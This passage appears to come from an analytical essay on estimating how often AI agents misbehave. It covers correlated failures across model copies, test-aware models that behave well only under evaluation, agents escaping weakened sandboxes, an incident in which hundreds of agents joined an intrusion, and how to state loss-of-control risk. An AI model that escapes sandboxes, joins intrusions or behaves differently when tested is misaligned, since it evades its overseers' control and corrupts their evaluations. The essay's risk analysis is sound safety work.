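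A thousand tests would easily reveal the bad model if it behaved the same way in tests, because it would misbehave about 100 times. But if it behaved well in every test, the developer would still have to assign a 1% chance to having the bad model after a thousand clean results.

Experiments on ordinary failures show that copies of a model can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of a model failed to meet their requirements on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

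Much of the overlap in models' errors occurs because some tasks are hard for any model. Task difficulty explained most of the shared errors in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Using models from different companies therefore helps avoid shared errors less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these models also give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These studies measured mistakes, so deliberate misbehavior could be more or less correlated than they found.

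Correlation between agents' behavior changes the chance of seeing any misbehavior. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of escaping, and their escapes are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. If they always act alike, that chance is 0.1%, but if one escapes, all 1,000 do. Agents can also influence each other. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. An analyst could count the intrusion as one event or as 700.

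New versions also shorten the record for each model. Mythos 5.2 was released about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A model that commits a serious act once a year on average has only about an 18% chance of committing one in ten weeks. A developer could combine the records of several versions, but the results for Mythos 5 would have overstated the rate for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox by a factor of 13. The next version could have a higher rate instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

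Developers can rerun old tests on each new version of an AI system, which cyber risk analysts can't do with each new criminal gang. The results can be compared across versions only if the new version is no better at recognizing the tests.

### Should developers state a rate anyway?

Anthropic mostly describes these risks in words. In its August 2026 report, it calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in some of the supporting claims. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the year's incidents. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Sherman Kent's colleagues had the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility" in 1951.

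A numerical range would avoid this confusion, as long as the developer specified the model, instructions, opportunities and time period it covered. For less serious misbehavior, developers already have enough data to give such a range. An operator choosing between two sandboxes needs to know how often agents escape from each, and a rough rate is more useful for that than a word such as "rare".

The case against rates is strongest for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system. SaferAI has suggested that its method for AI misuse could extend to this. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), who include a SaferAI researcher, answer in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". There is no accepted way to divide the path to a catastrophe into steps, no catastrophe has happened,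 and tests of propensity are too immature to provide reliable inputs. They recommend also examining the organization around the model, for example whether anyone has clear authority to pause it.

Their objection applies more to some kinds of misbehavior than to others. Four break-ins and a 3.1% test result are evidence about agents that overstep their limits, even if they are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. But people may mistake such figures for estimates of that risk. A model that leaves a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios doesn't have a 3.1% chance of escaping human control, and nobody knows how to convert one figure into the other.

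When a system's propensity to misbehave is too uncertain to guide a decision, the alternative is to assume that it will misbehave and limit the harm it can do. AISI similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.
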